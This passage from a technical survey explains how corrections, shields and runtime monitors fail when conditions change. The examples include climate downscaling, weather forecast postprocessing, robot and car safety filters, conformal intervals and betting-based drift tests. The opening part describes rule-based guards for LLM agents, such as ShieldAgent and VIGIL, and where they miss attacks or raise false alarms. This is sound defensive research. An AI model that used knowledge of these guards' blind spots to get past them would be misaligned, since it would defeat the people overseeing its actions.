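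Even rules about actions fail if the record is incomplete. Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each requiring an earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data or sending money. They applied the rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. The recordings contained no approvals, so the rules flagged every action of a risky type. They flagged 70% of successful attacks, but also 29% of runs without an attack. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of successful attacks and 79% of runs without an attack. The researchers only replayed old runs, so they couldn't measure how many tasks an agent would have failed with the rules in place.

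Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, use language models to make the judgements that fixed code can't. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and rewrites them in formal logic. When an agent proposes an action, models and other tools decide which statements in the relevant rules are true, such as whether a message contains private data. Each rule r has a learned weight θ_r, and the system compares acting with not acting:

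probability ∝ e^(sum of θ_r over the rules that are satisfied)

Suppose an action breaks one rule with a weight of 2 and doesn't affect the others. Acting then gets a probability of 0.12 and not acting gets 0.88. ShieldAgent allows the action only if the first probability minus the second, here −0.76, is at least the user's threshold. The weights reduce false alarms from badly extracted rules, but they can also allow actions that break a rule. ShieldAgent has no worst-case guarantee like that of shields computed from a model of the environment.

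On Chen and colleagues' own test set, the guard's verdicts were about 91% accurate, and it wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases. They also had the guard give a web agent feedback at every step. The share of the agent's successfully completed tasks that complied with the policy rose from 23% to 51% on the software platform GitLab, and from 68% to 81% on a map website.

Using a language model also adds delay. *VIGIL* (2026) uses an LLM to translate instructions for agents into rules that a logic solver can check, and this translation accounts for 92.5% of its delay.

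| System | What checks the action | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | Fixed code | Microseconds per decision |
| AgentSpec | Fixed code, in most rules | 1–3 milliseconds per check |
| VIGIL | Logic solver, after translation by an LLM | 4.4 seconds per run |
| ShieldAgent | Language models and weighted rules | 31–34 seconds per case |

Newer systems differ in how much they leave to the LLM. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), an LLM judges the whole conversation against the written policy. In *ActGov* (2026), the LLM only sorts facts into fixed categories, such as whether an account number came from the user or from an email, and fixed rules then decide whether the call may run. The LLM can make fewer kinds of mistakes this way, but if it attributes an emailed account number to the user, the rules will make the wrong decision, just as a braking filter does when it gets the wrong distance.

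## How corrections and safety layers fail when conditions change

A correction or safety layer can fail even with accurate inputs if the world no longer behaves as it did when engineers built the layer. The layer hasn't changed, so its calculations look as sound as before.

### When a correction does harm

Suppose a base model used to read 2 degrees too high, so its correction layer subtracts 2 degrees. If the model's error grows to 3 degrees, the corrected output is only 1 degree too high. But if the error shrinks to 0.5 degrees, the corrected output is 1.5 degrees too low, which is worse than having no correction.

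Write b for the past bias and c for the present one. Subtracting b leaves an error of c − b, so the correction helps only if:

|c − b| < |c|

Squaring both sides and cancelling c² gives b² < 2bc, so c/b must be greater than 1/2. The present bias must therefore have the same sign as the past bias and be more than half as large.

| Present bias | After subtracting 2 | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|---|
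| 3 | 1 | Helps |
| 2 | 0 | Removes the bias |
| 1 | −1 | Makes no difference |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | Harms |
| 0 | −2 | Harms |
| −1 | −3 | Harms |

The correction can become harmful if the bias shrinks or changes sign, but not if the bias grows, since the correction still removes 2 degrees of a larger bias. People may not think to check the correction when the bias shrinks, because a smaller bias is usually good news.

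Random errors don't change this condition, because the mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the variance. If the correction depends on the input, the condition applies to each input separately, so a correction can reduce the error on most inputs and increase it on a few while the average error still improves.

### Testing a correction on a simulated future

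Climate researchers often train corrections on past decades and apply them to projections for the end of the century. They can't check the results, because nobody has measurements from the 2090s. A team at the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), part of the US agency NOAA, gets around this with a *perfect-model experiment*, in which a detailed simulation stands in for measurements of both the past and the future. GFDL's *The Stationarity Assumption in Statistical Downscaling* describes the steps:

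1. Run a climate model with 25 km cells for recent decades, and again for the end of the century with high greenhouse gas emissions. Treat its output as the measurements.
2. Smooth that output onto a grid with 200 km cells. Treat the smoothed version as the base model.
3. Train a correction to recover the detailed values from the smoothed ones, using only the recent decades.
4. Apply the correction to the smoothed future and compare the result with the detailed future.

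Climate researchers call this kind of correction *statistical downscaling* because it also adds local detail. Despite the word "perfect," the climate model can have errors. Its simulated future doesn't have to come true, as long as it differs from the past in roughly the way the real future might.

Lanzante, Dixon and colleagues (2018), in *Some Pitfalls in Statistical Downscaling of Future Climate*, report that one correction removed about 50% of the error in daily maximum temperature in the past but only 30–40% in the future. If the uncorrected error stays the same, the error left after correction grows by 20–40%. The correction still helped on average. Its errors grew most along coasts, in summer and under stronger warming.

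### A hot coast and a mountain without snow

Lanzante and colleagues examined two places where corrections failed badly. They used two versions of quantile mapping, which matches the base model's distribution to the measured one. The *raw* version corrects the temperatures directly. The *anomaly* version first subtracts the base model's average for that time of year, taken from the same period, and adds it back at the end.

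The first place is Sixmile Bend in southern Florida. The 200 km cell there covers both land and sea, and the sea keeps the cell's temperature low and steady, so the base model is too cold, especially on hot days. In the simulated future, both the model and the stand-in measurements are about 5 degrees warmer, so most future days are hotter than any day in the base model's past. Because the raw version has no past examples of such days, it follows a common rule and adds the same amount as for the hottest past day.

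Some invented temperatures show the effect:

| | Cool day | Typical day | Hot day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past: base model | 26 | 28 | 30 |
| Past: measurement | 26 | 30 | 34 |
| Future: base model | 31 | 33 | 35 |
| Future: measurement | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| Future: raw version | 35 | 37 | 39 |

The hottest past day needed 4 extra degrees, so the correction adds 4 degrees to every future day. This changes the model's average error in this future from 2 degrees too cold to 2 degrees too hot. Lanzante and colleagues found the same reversal of sign along real stretches of coast in their simulation. The anomaly version avoids the reversal by subtracting the average, which removes the warming. A typical future day then looks like a typical past day and gets the right correction of 2 degrees.

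The second place is a high-altitude cell near Carbondale, Colorado, in May. In the past, snow covered the ground on some days and kept the air cold. The base model's 200 km cell includes lower ground without snow, so on those days the model was too warm, often by about 10 degrees. On days without snow, it was roughly right. In the simulated future, there is no snow in May, so the base model needs little correction.

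The raw version does well here because warm future days resemble the warm, snow-free days of the past. The anomaly version first removes the warming, which makes future days look like past days with snow, and then cools them by several degrees. It therefore underestimates the warming.

The table gives a skill score that uses the root mean square error, where higher is better.

| Place | Version | Skill in the past | Skill in the future |
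|---|---|---|---|
| Sixmile Bend, July | Raw | 42.8 | 5.1 |
| Sixmile Bend, July | Anomaly | 39.9 | 42.1 |
| Carbondale, May | Raw | 29.0 | 71.2 |
| Carbondale, May | Anomaly | 21.8 | 24.7 |

### Why past data miss the problem

The past scores in the table come from *cross-validation*, the usual test for a correction. Researchers train the correction on part of the past data and test it on the rest. The raw version scores higher in both places, so someone who chose by these scores would make the right choice in Colorado and a very bad one in Florida.

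Cross-validation can't detect this because the held-out years come from the same climate as the training years, so their bias is close to b, whatever c turns out to be later. The flaw in the raw version's rule for record temperatures stays hidden because very few past days are hot enough to trigger the rule, so it hardly affects the score. In Florida's simulated future, the rule determines the correction on most days. Lanzante and colleagues explain that researchers developed such methods to refine data from the past, where a crude rule for rare cases was good enough.

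Dixon and Lanzante (2018), in *Evaluating the performance of statistical downscaling and bias correction methods*, conclude that tests on historical data are unlikely to predict when and where a method will make large errors in future projections. Agreement between corrected models is also weak evidence that their projections are accurate. Zhang and Soden (2019) found that corrections made models agree on present rainfall over land but didn't reduce the uncertainty in their projections. This makes sense because the correction pulls every model towards the same past measurements.

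Some corrections make predictions worse. Lanzante and colleagues cite another team's perfect-model experiment for California's Sierra Nevada, in which two popular correction methods predicted late-century temperatures less accurately than the uncorrected model. They suspect that melting snow was the cause there too.

Lanzante and colleagues still say that the corrections add considerable value in most cases. Their test used high emissions and a climate that responds strongly to them, so errors should be smaller if the climate warms less. But their base model differed from the measurements only in its resolution. Real climate models also get physical processes wrong, and those errors may change in ways this design can't reveal.

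### Newer learned corrections

More powerful learning methods haven't solved the problem. *CORDEX-ML-Bench* (Rampal, González-Abad and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 model configurations from 13 institutions, including recent generative networks, in a perfect-model experiment. The models had to turn 200 km data into daily temperature and rainfall on a 10 km grid for the European Alps, New Zealand and southern Africa. Some first make a simple prediction and then learn the residual, like the additive correction layers described earlier.

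The teams trained their models in two ways, once on 1961–1980 only and once with 2080–2099 added. The organizers tested them on 2041–2060 and kept the correct values secret until the teams had submitted their predictions. Models trained only on the earlier period systematically underestimated how much the climate would change, while those also trained on the later period did considerably better.

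That improvement has two possible causes. The second group was trained on twice as many years of data, and the test period fell between two training periods, so the models no longer had to extrapolate. Rampal and colleagues emphasize the second explanation. In practice, data for 2080–2099 can only come from a simulation, so this remedy replaces the assumption that the past relation will hold with the assumption that the simulated future is accurate.

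Tests of this kind are becoming standard. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) requires data-driven climate models to train on one climate model's historical output and then predict that model's future. It warns that a learned model can pass by chance, especially if that future isn't very different from the past. It encourages developers to repeat the test with two more climate models.

In *NSBC*, Yu, Anderson and colleagues use a harder version of this test, with one climate model as the base model and another standing in for measurements. They trained a network on 1950–2021 to predict how the bias between the two changes, then tested it on 2022–2099. They report that it captures future temperature changes more accurately. But the bias between two models may not change the same way as the bias between a model and the real climate.

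### When someone upgrades the base model

A weather model's bias changes over decades as the climate changes, but it can also change overnight when the model's software is upgraded. If an upgrade reduces the bias from 2 degrees to 0.5, the old 2-degree correction immediately overshoots by 1.5 degrees, making forecasts less accurate than with no correction.

*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) describes an unusually long test of eight corrections for the German weather service's wind gust forecasts. The researchers trained the corrections on data from 2010 to 2015 and applied them without retraining until 2023. During that time, the weather service upgraded its model in March 2017, May 2018 and February 2021, which drastically changed the model's systematic errors. For each day, the researchers listed the forecasts that could still be the best so far, at a confidence level of 90%.

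Averaged over all 166 weather stations, the uncorrected forecast was the first to drop off the list, and two neural networks stayed on it throughout. The old corrections were therefore still useful over the whole period, despite the upgrades. Results were less stable at individual stations. At 55 of them, some corrections dropped off the list and returned towards the end, and on average the lists grew longer after the last upgrade. A correction's rank at the start of the test was therefore a poor guide to its rank seven years later.

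The lists only compare forecasts with each other, using averages since 2016, so they don't show how much accuracy each correction lost after an upgrade. Even the best correction may have become less accurate.

*Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* (2020), a review, notes that corrections that keep learning from recent data also often lose accuracy after a model change, until enough new data has come in. It says the ideal solution is to produce hindcasts with the new version and use them to measure the new bias directly.

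Corrections that read a model's internal state may be even more sensitive to upgrades. For example, retraining a safety classifier can change the meaning of the internal values that Sandoval and Topcu's probes read, even if the classifier's verdicts hardly change.

### A shield with an outdated risk

Safety layers don't subtract a bias, but they do rely on numbers measured in the past. Suppose a robot has to walk through a corridor with four exposed steps, where any slip means a fall. If the chance of slipping is p at each step, the risk of the whole crossing is:

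risk = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

The specification allows the robot a 5% risk of falling on each crossing. The shield's model puts p at 1%, which gives a risk of 3.9%, so the shield allows the crossing. Then the floor wears smooth and p rises to 3%, which raises the risk to 11.5%. The shield still allows the crossing because its model still puts p at 1%, just as the drone's shield kept using its old table in stronger wind.

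The shield had little room for error. The risk reaches the 5% limit when p is about 1.27%, so a floor only slightly more slippery than expected pushes the risk over the limit.

An outdated shield can also be worse than no shield. Suppose the only other route has a risk of 8%. The shield blocks it for exceeding the limit and sends the robot through the corridor, where the real risk is higher. Without the shield, the robot might have taken the safer route. An outdated correction does harm in the same way, by replacing a better output with a worse one.

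### Brakes weaker than the model assumes

In continuous control, the outdated number may be a physical limit. Suppose the car from the earlier examples is travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. A wet road or worn tyres reduce its braking from 8 to 5 m/s², so its stopping distance rises from 25 to 40 metres. A Simplex switch that still assumes 8 m/s² calculates that the car has 5 metres to spare and lets it hold its speed. But the car should have started braking 10 metres earlier, and even if it now brakes fully, it will hit the obstacle at 10 m/s.

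If the switch waits until the last moment allowed by its model, the speed at impact is:

impact speed = v·√(1 − actual braking/modelled braking)

If the brakes deliver 5 m/s² instead of 8, the car hits the obstacle at 12.2 m/s. Even small errors matter because of the square root. At 7.9 m/s², a loss of just over 1%, the car still hits the obstacle at 2.2 m/s. Real designs therefore add a margin.

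The barrier filter from the earlier comparison, with α = 1, does better because it starts braking sooner. The table shows the results when the brakes deliver only 5 m/s² and the learned controller keeps proposing to hold 20 m/s.

| Safety layer | Braking assumed | Starts braking at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex switch | 8 m/s² | 25 m | Hits the obstacle at 12 m/s |
| Barrier filter | 8 m/s² | 45 m | Hits the obstacle at 6 m/s |
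| Simplex switch | 5 m/s² | 40 m | Stops in time |
| Barrier filter | 5 m/s² | 60 m | Stops in time |

The barrier filter starts braking early, which works like an extra margin, although its guarantee no longer holds and neither does the switch's. At first, it commands only gentle braking, which the weak brakes can deliver. By the time it commands more than 5 m/s², the car is about 23 metres from the obstacle and needs about 27 metres to stop.

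### How the two failures differ

A correction usually degrades gradually. If the bias changes by half a degree, the corrected output changes by half a degree too. As with the ageing thermometer, nothing signals the failure, and users can detect it only by comparing the output with new values from the trusted reference. Those values arrive weeks later for a monthly forecast, and too late to be useful for a projection of the 2090s.

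A safety layer fails when it keeps relying on a safety proof whose assumptions are false. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) notes that no guarantee is possible in that case. The layer's calculations still indicate safety, so the car's filter reports a safety margin that doesn't exist.

Once the guarantee is lost, safety depends on the learned component, which the engineers didn't trust. An accident won't necessarily follow. A car with weak brakes is in no danger on an empty road, and a good learned controller may slow down for a wet road without help.

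A false assumption in a safety filter can show up directly in measurements. If the filter commands braking at 8 m/s² and the car slows at only 5 m/s², the filter's model is wrong. But a car that rarely brakes hard may produce this evidence only in an emergency, when it is too late to help.

### Planning for the worst case

Designers can avoid these failures by building the layer for the worst conditions they expect. A shield designed for a 3% chance of slipping blocks the corridor, and a switch designed for a deceleration of 5 m/s² starts braking at 40 metres. Both guarantees then hold for every value in the expected range, even if the true value changes from day to day.

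The drawback, as with the car built for icy roads, is needless caution in good conditions. The robot has to take a detour even when the floor is dry, and if no other route meets the limit, it can't go at all.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured a similar drawback in shields whose probabilities are estimated from samples. They compared a shield that used the best estimate of each probability with one that assumed the worst value in a range around each estimate. They tested both in three simulated environments, with two variants of each, and took between 10 and 20,000 samples of every action in every state.

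With small and medium samples, the best-estimate shield tended to earn high rewards but often missed the required safety level. The worst-case shield met that level whenever the program could build it, but earned less. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the probability ranges from small samples were so wide that no shield could satisfy the specification. With more samples, the worst-case shield's rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each measurement of safety used only 15 test runs, averaged over three training runs, so the experiment can't measure small failure rates precisely.

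In the corridor example, if the robot slips 10 times in 1,000 trial steps, the best estimate of p is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. At 1.8%, the top of the interval, crossing carries a risk of about 7%, so the worst-case shield blocks the corridor. After 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%. The worst-case risk falls to just under 5%, and the shield allows the crossing.

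More data makes this shield less restrictive, but it also leaves less protection against later changes. The interval covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample, and all the samples come from the old floor. If p later rises to 3%, the shield with 10,000 samples sends the robot through the corridor, while the shield with 1,000 would keep it out. To allow for change, designers have to widen the interval using their own judgement about what could happen. Updating the model during use could avoid some of the extra caution, but as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) points out, provable safety then requires a guarantee that the updated model is accurate.

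A correction can be cautious in the same way. Suppose engineers expect a bias of 2 degrees but think it could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3. Subtracting a correction does not increase the error as long as the correction is at most twice the true bias, so the largest correction that is safe across the whole range is 1 degree. If the bias is still 2 degrees, this cautious correction leaves an error of 1 degree that the full correction would have removed. If the bias could disappear or change sign, no constant correction is safe, however small.

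## Detecting at run time that an assumption has failed

A correction or safety layer does not itself indicate when one of its assumptions becomes false. Engineers therefore add a *runtime monitor*, a component that watches the running system and reports when a stated condition no longer holds. The failures it can detect depend on what it watches.

### Inputs, outputs and assumptions

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplified example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from age alone. If a hospital starts to see more young adults, the inputs change but the predictions stay good, because the training data contained many young adults and their risk is low and easy to predict. If the patients become much older than those in the training data, the predictions may fail. If a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to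 children, the patients' ages look normal but the predictions for children are wrong.

A monitor that checks only the inputs raises a needless alarm about the young adults and misses the microbe. Comparing predictions with diagnoses gets both cases right, but only after the diagnoses arrive.

A monitor can also check an assumption directly, for example by comparing the braking a filter commands with the braking the car delivers. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, discuss a similar check for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. Engineers specify the conditions the system was designed for, such as positions, speeds and weather, and a monitor checks that the aircraft is within them.

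| What the monitor watches | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whether inputs look unfamiliar | A sample of normal inputs | A changed relation behind familiar inputs |
| Whether outputs are still accurate | Correct answers, soon after each output | Errors that do their damage before the answers arrive |
| Whether a stated assumption holds | A model that states it and a measurement that tests it | Failures within the stated conditions, and assumptions nobody wrote down |

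Checking for unfamiliar inputs is popular because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. But Dario and colleagues point out that a model can succeed on unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) compared monitors on popular datasets and found that very good results at spotting unfamiliar inputs can give a false impression of safety. Ranking monitors by this ability also failed to identify the one best at catching errors. The gate that switched off climate corrections in unfamiliar air has the same limitation. Some monitors, like the probes that corrected safety classifiers, instead try to predict the model's errors from its internal state.

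### Intervals from past errors

To check whether outputs are still accurate, a monitor needs an estimate of how large errors normally are. *Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next prediction.

Suppose engineers compare a temperature model with 99 measurements not used to train it, and the 90th smallest error is 3 degrees. If the next forecast is 20 degrees, the interval runs from 17 to 23. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and therefore at most 3 degrees. This works for any model, but a bad one gets wide intervals.

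The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the data is equally probable. Drift violates this assumption. If a sensor gets worse with age, the newest error tends to be the largest, so its rank is no longer random and the interval misses more than 10% of the time.

Even without drift, the 90% is an average over all cases. If one day in five is stormy, the interval can contain the true temperature on every calm day but only half of the stormy days, and the overall rate is still 90%.

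### Adjusting the interval after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability and adjust the interval as results come in:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))

Here α is the target miss rate and α(t) is the setting used at step t. The interval at that step is just wide enough to have covered a fraction 1 − α(t) of past errors. The term err(t) is 1 if the true outcome falls outside the interval and 0 otherwise. The step size γ sets how fast the method reacts.

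Take α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, with α(1) = 0.1. If the first interval misses, the update is:

α(2) = 0.1 + 0.02 × (0.1 − 1) = 0.082

The next interval is wider, because it has to cover 91.8% of past errors instead of 90%. If it contains the outcome, the setting goes back up a little:

α(3) = 0.082 + 0.02 × (0.1 − 0) = 0.084

A miss lowers the setting by 0.018 and a hit raises it by 0.002, so nine hits cancel one miss. The setting therefore stays level only if one interval in ten misses.

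Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any sequence of data, the miss rate over T steps satisfies:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(T·γ)

The proof relies on α(t) staying bounded. When α(t) drops below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so α(t) rises again. When it exceeds 1, the interval is empty and always misses, so α(t) falls. Since each excess miss lowers α(t), a bounded α(t) means a bounded number of excess misses.

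With the numbers above, the bound is 46/T. After 100 steps it is 46 percentage points, which barely constrains the miss rate. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate must be between 5.4% and 14.6%, and after 10,000 steps, within half a percentage point of 10%.

This guarantee holds only on average, so it doesn't protect any particular moment. Suppose 10 of 1,000 steps are dangerous. The method could miss on all 10 and on 90 of the others and still have a miss rate of exactly 10%. Misses can also come in a row. If the setting starts at 0.1, it takes six consecutive misses to push it below 0. A car that updates ten times per second at 20 m/s travels 12 metres in that time. The interval then becomes infinitely wide, so it can't be wrong, but it gives no information about where the obstacle is. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over a stream as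 a weaker guarantee than the one available for exchangeable data.

A larger γ reacts faster but makes the intervals jump between too wide and too narrow. Gibbs and Candès set γ to 0.005 to predict how much stock prices would swing from day to day. For some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, the coverage of intervals with a fixed setting was far from 90%. The adaptive intervals did well for all 12 stocks examined, with coverage that varied about as much as chance alone would explain. But the test measured coverage over windows of 500 trading days, so it can't show how the method did on the worst days.

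The method also needs the true outcome after every step, which is available daily for stock prices but not for monthly forecasts.

### Betting against the assumption

Adaptive intervals adjust to change but don't raise an alarm. Raising one requires a statistical test, and ordinary tests don't suit continuous monitoring. Suppose engineers test a healthy system once an hour, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. After 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a fundamental trap, because a test repeated on an endless stream will eventually raise an alarm even if the model is perfectly stable.

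Newer methods avoid the trap by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the system has got worse. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use this rule:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ(z − ε))

The loss z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct output, ε is the highest error rate the engineers tolerate, and λ is the size of the bet. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 2, an error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 2.8 and a correct output multiplies it by 0.8. If 10% of outputs are wrong, the average factor is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to gain. If 30% are wrong, the average factor is 1.4, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 20 steps.

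The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 0.05. By *Ville's inequality*, the chance of an alarm in a healthy system is at most δ, however long the monitor runs. To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If more than 5% of healthy runs got that far, the average final wealth would be above the starting wealth of 1, which is impossible with fair bets. The same reasoning showed earlier that a shield's running budget limits the risk of a whole run.

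Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on several data streams, including one from satellite images spanning 16 years. They trained a classifier on the first 11 years and monitored it on the last five, as land use changed. A simple running average of the errors reacted quickly but raised too many false alarms. The betting monitor stayed within its false-alarm limit but took somewhat longer to detect changes. It requires the correct answer after every output, and the bound on its detection delay is worse for later changes.

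Late changes take longer to detect because the gambler usually loses money while the system is healthy. In the example, 1,000 normal steps would typically shrink the gambler's wealth to almost nothing. If the error rate then rose to 30%, the gambler would need about 660 steps, instead of 20, to reach a wealth of 20. Timans and colleagues reduce such losses by adjusting the bet to recent errors.

In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) split the initial wealth among many gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each holds its share without betting until its starting time. In the example, the gambler that starts at step 1,001 gets only about 1/69,000 of the wealth but hasn't lost any of it. With the same bets, it brings the total to 20 in about 93 steps.

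Their monitor checks inputs, so it doesn't need correct answers. For each new image, a program calculates how uncertain a classifier is and ranks the result against a fixed set of reference images. If nothing has changed, the ranks average out in the middle, and the bets are that they won't. The reference set has to stay fixed because, if new images were added, those from after a change would make later ones look normal, as *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also explains. A small deduction from every bet allows for the reference set being only a sample, and there is a second small chance that the guarantee fails because that sample is unrepresentative.

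Liu and colleagues ran the monitor on up to 8,000 clean photographs and then switched to heavily corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images, when the switch came after 8,000 clean images, the monitor took a median of 51 images to raise the alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier betting test. It detected 82% of the changes within 100 images, and the earlier test detected none that quickly. The false alarm rate stayed below the 5% limit. But the earlier test was faster when the switch came after only 125 clean images.

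Liu and colleagues also prove that if a test limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, its detection delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the time before the change, because the test has to get stricter over time. Older methods limit only the average rate of false alarms, and their delay doesn't have to grow. They may suit a machine whose operators can check an occasional false alarm and restart the monitor.

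The guarantee can also make a test much less sensitive. In an experiment in *Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026), a betting test detected 17–67% of artificial shifts, depending on the data stream, while a generic test without the guarantee detected 79–89%. On one stream, the betting test raised false alarms in 1.3% of runs against a limit of 5%, so it was stricter than it had to be.

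Running two betting tests together can help find the cause of a change. Prinster and colleagues use one test for the inputs and another for the prediction errors, which they adjust for mild changes in the inputs. In their simulated version of the sepsis example, a shift towards young adults triggered only the input test, so the system adapted without an alarm. When the relation between age and risk changed, only the error test was triggered, which suggested a cause such as a new microbe.

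### Predicting danger from images

The monitors described so far detect a change after it has begun. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, try to predict trouble instead. Their program uses a robot's recent camera images, without a model of how the robot moves, to estimate the chance that the robot will still be safe a set number of frames later. They tested it on a simulated racing car that has to stay on the track, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical car that has to stay in its lane.

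Some versions predict directly from past images whether the situation will be safe. Others first forecast future camera images, then use a second network, the *evaluator*, to classify the forecast as safe or unsafe. For the racing car, the most accurate version used a forecasting step, but it still misclassified 18% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 60 frames ahead, and 36% when predicting 180 frames ahead.

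Forecast images can be distorted in ways that were absent from the evaluator's training data. The table shows how often the evaluator classified unsafe images as safe. Each distorted set contained 500 hand-labelled forecast images.

| System | Normal images | Distorted images | Distorted images, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Pole balancing | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
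| Physical car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

The adaptation needs no labels. The program makes several altered copies of an image, for example with a different rotation or contrast, and adjusts the evaluator so that it gives a confident and consistent answer for all of them. This helped in all three systems, but a network's answers can be confident and consistent and still be wrong.

Mao and colleagues also use conformal prediction to attach a margin of error to each predicted chance. They sort the predictions into groups and find a margin for each group that should cover the difference between predicted and actual safety rates in at least 95% of samples. In testing, the margins covered 96–98.5%. For the racing car, they averaged 9 percentage points, so a predicted 80% chance of staying on the track means roughly 71–89%.

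These margins describe averages over a group, not individual predictions, and they are reliable only if new runs resemble the old ones. Mao and colleagues expect unfamiliar situations to produce less certain predictions and therefore wider margins. But the program calculates each group's margin in advance from familiar data, so a confident prediction gets the same margin whether it is right or wrong.

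### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a monitor detects 95% of real trouble and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal steps. That sounds reliable, but if real trouble occurs in only one step in a thousand, most of its alarms are false. In a million steps:

- 1,000 steps have real trouble, and the monitor detects 950 of them.
- 999,000 steps are normal, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 9,990 of them.

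About 9% of the alarms are real (950/(950 + 9,990)). A car that checks ten times per second would raise a false alarm about every ten seconds.

Detecting more of the real cases barely raises the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the monitor caught all 1,000, only 9% of its alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% instead would raise that share to 49%.

Another option is to wait for two alarms in a row. If the two checks were independent and the trouble lasted for both, detection would fall to about 90% and false alarms to 0.01%, so about 90% of alarms would be real. In practice, the checks are often not independent, because whatever confused the monitor once, such as a shadow on the road, is often still there a tenth of a second later. Waiting for a second check also delays the response.

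Betting tests limit false alarms over the whole run instead of per step, but they need many more observations. At ten images per second, a delay of 51 images is about 5 seconds, during which the car travels 102 metres. These tests are therefore better suited to gradual changes, like worn brakes or a dirty lens, than to sudden obstacles.

### From alarm to fallback

If 91% of alarms are false, the response to an alarm must cause little disruption. A car can slow down slightly or keep a larger distance at each alarm, but it can't make an emergency stop every ten seconds. Engineers can use a low threshold for mild responses and a higher one for drastic ones. With a betting test, a car could slow down when the wealth reaches 5 and pull over when it reaches 100. If the assumption holds, the chance that the wealth ever reaches these levels is at most 20% and 1%, respectively.

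Switching off a correction layer after an alarm makes the output worse if the base model's bias has grown, because the old correction still helps. After an alarm about accuracy, the corrected and uncorrected outputs should therefore be compared on recent measurements. When the alarm is about unfamiliar inputs, there are no such measurements, so the safest response may be to send the case to a person.

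In a machine that has to keep moving, the alarm usually hands control to a fallback, which must not depend on the part that has failed. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a robot whose learned perception becomes unreliable and whose fallback uses only the measurements that are still trustworthy. A robot with less information can't stay safe everywhere, so the designers look for *recovery sets*, regions where it can stay safe without knowing its full state. They also change the robot's normal behavior so that the fallback remains feasible at all times.

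For the car, this means keeping enough clear road ahead for both the monitor's delay and the stop:

clear distance ≥ v·t + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, t is the time from the start of the problem until the brakes respond, and b is the deceleration. At 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s² and t = 0.5 seconds, the car needs 10 + 25 = 35 metres. If the problem is that the brakes have weakened to 5 m/s², it needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The car has to keep that distance before any alarm, because by the time the alarm comes, it has already travelled the first 10 metres.

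A slow monitor limits a car's speed more than weak brakes do. With 50 metres of clear road, good brakes and a monitor that takes 5.1 seconds to raise an alarm, the car would have to stay below 9 m/s to stop in time.

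## Updating a correction or a shield after a change

Engineers can refit a correction or rebuild a shield from newer data, either after an alarm or on a schedule. Recent data describe the present better, but there are fewer of them, so engineers have to decide how far back the data should go.

### How much past data to use

Suppose a base model's bias drifts by d degrees per step, and each comparison with the trusted reference contains random noise with standard deviation σ. The correction subtracts the average error of the last n steps. Averaging reduces the variance of the noise to σ²/n. But the errors in the average are (n + 1)/2 steps old on average, so the correction lags behind the true bias by d(n + 1)/2:

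expected squared error of the correction = σ²/n + (d(n + 1)/2)²

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The table uses σ = 2 degrees and d = 0.05 degrees per step, and its last column is the square root of the total.

| Window (steps) | Noise term | Lag term | Typical error (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 14 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
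| 30 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 6.38 | 2.53 |

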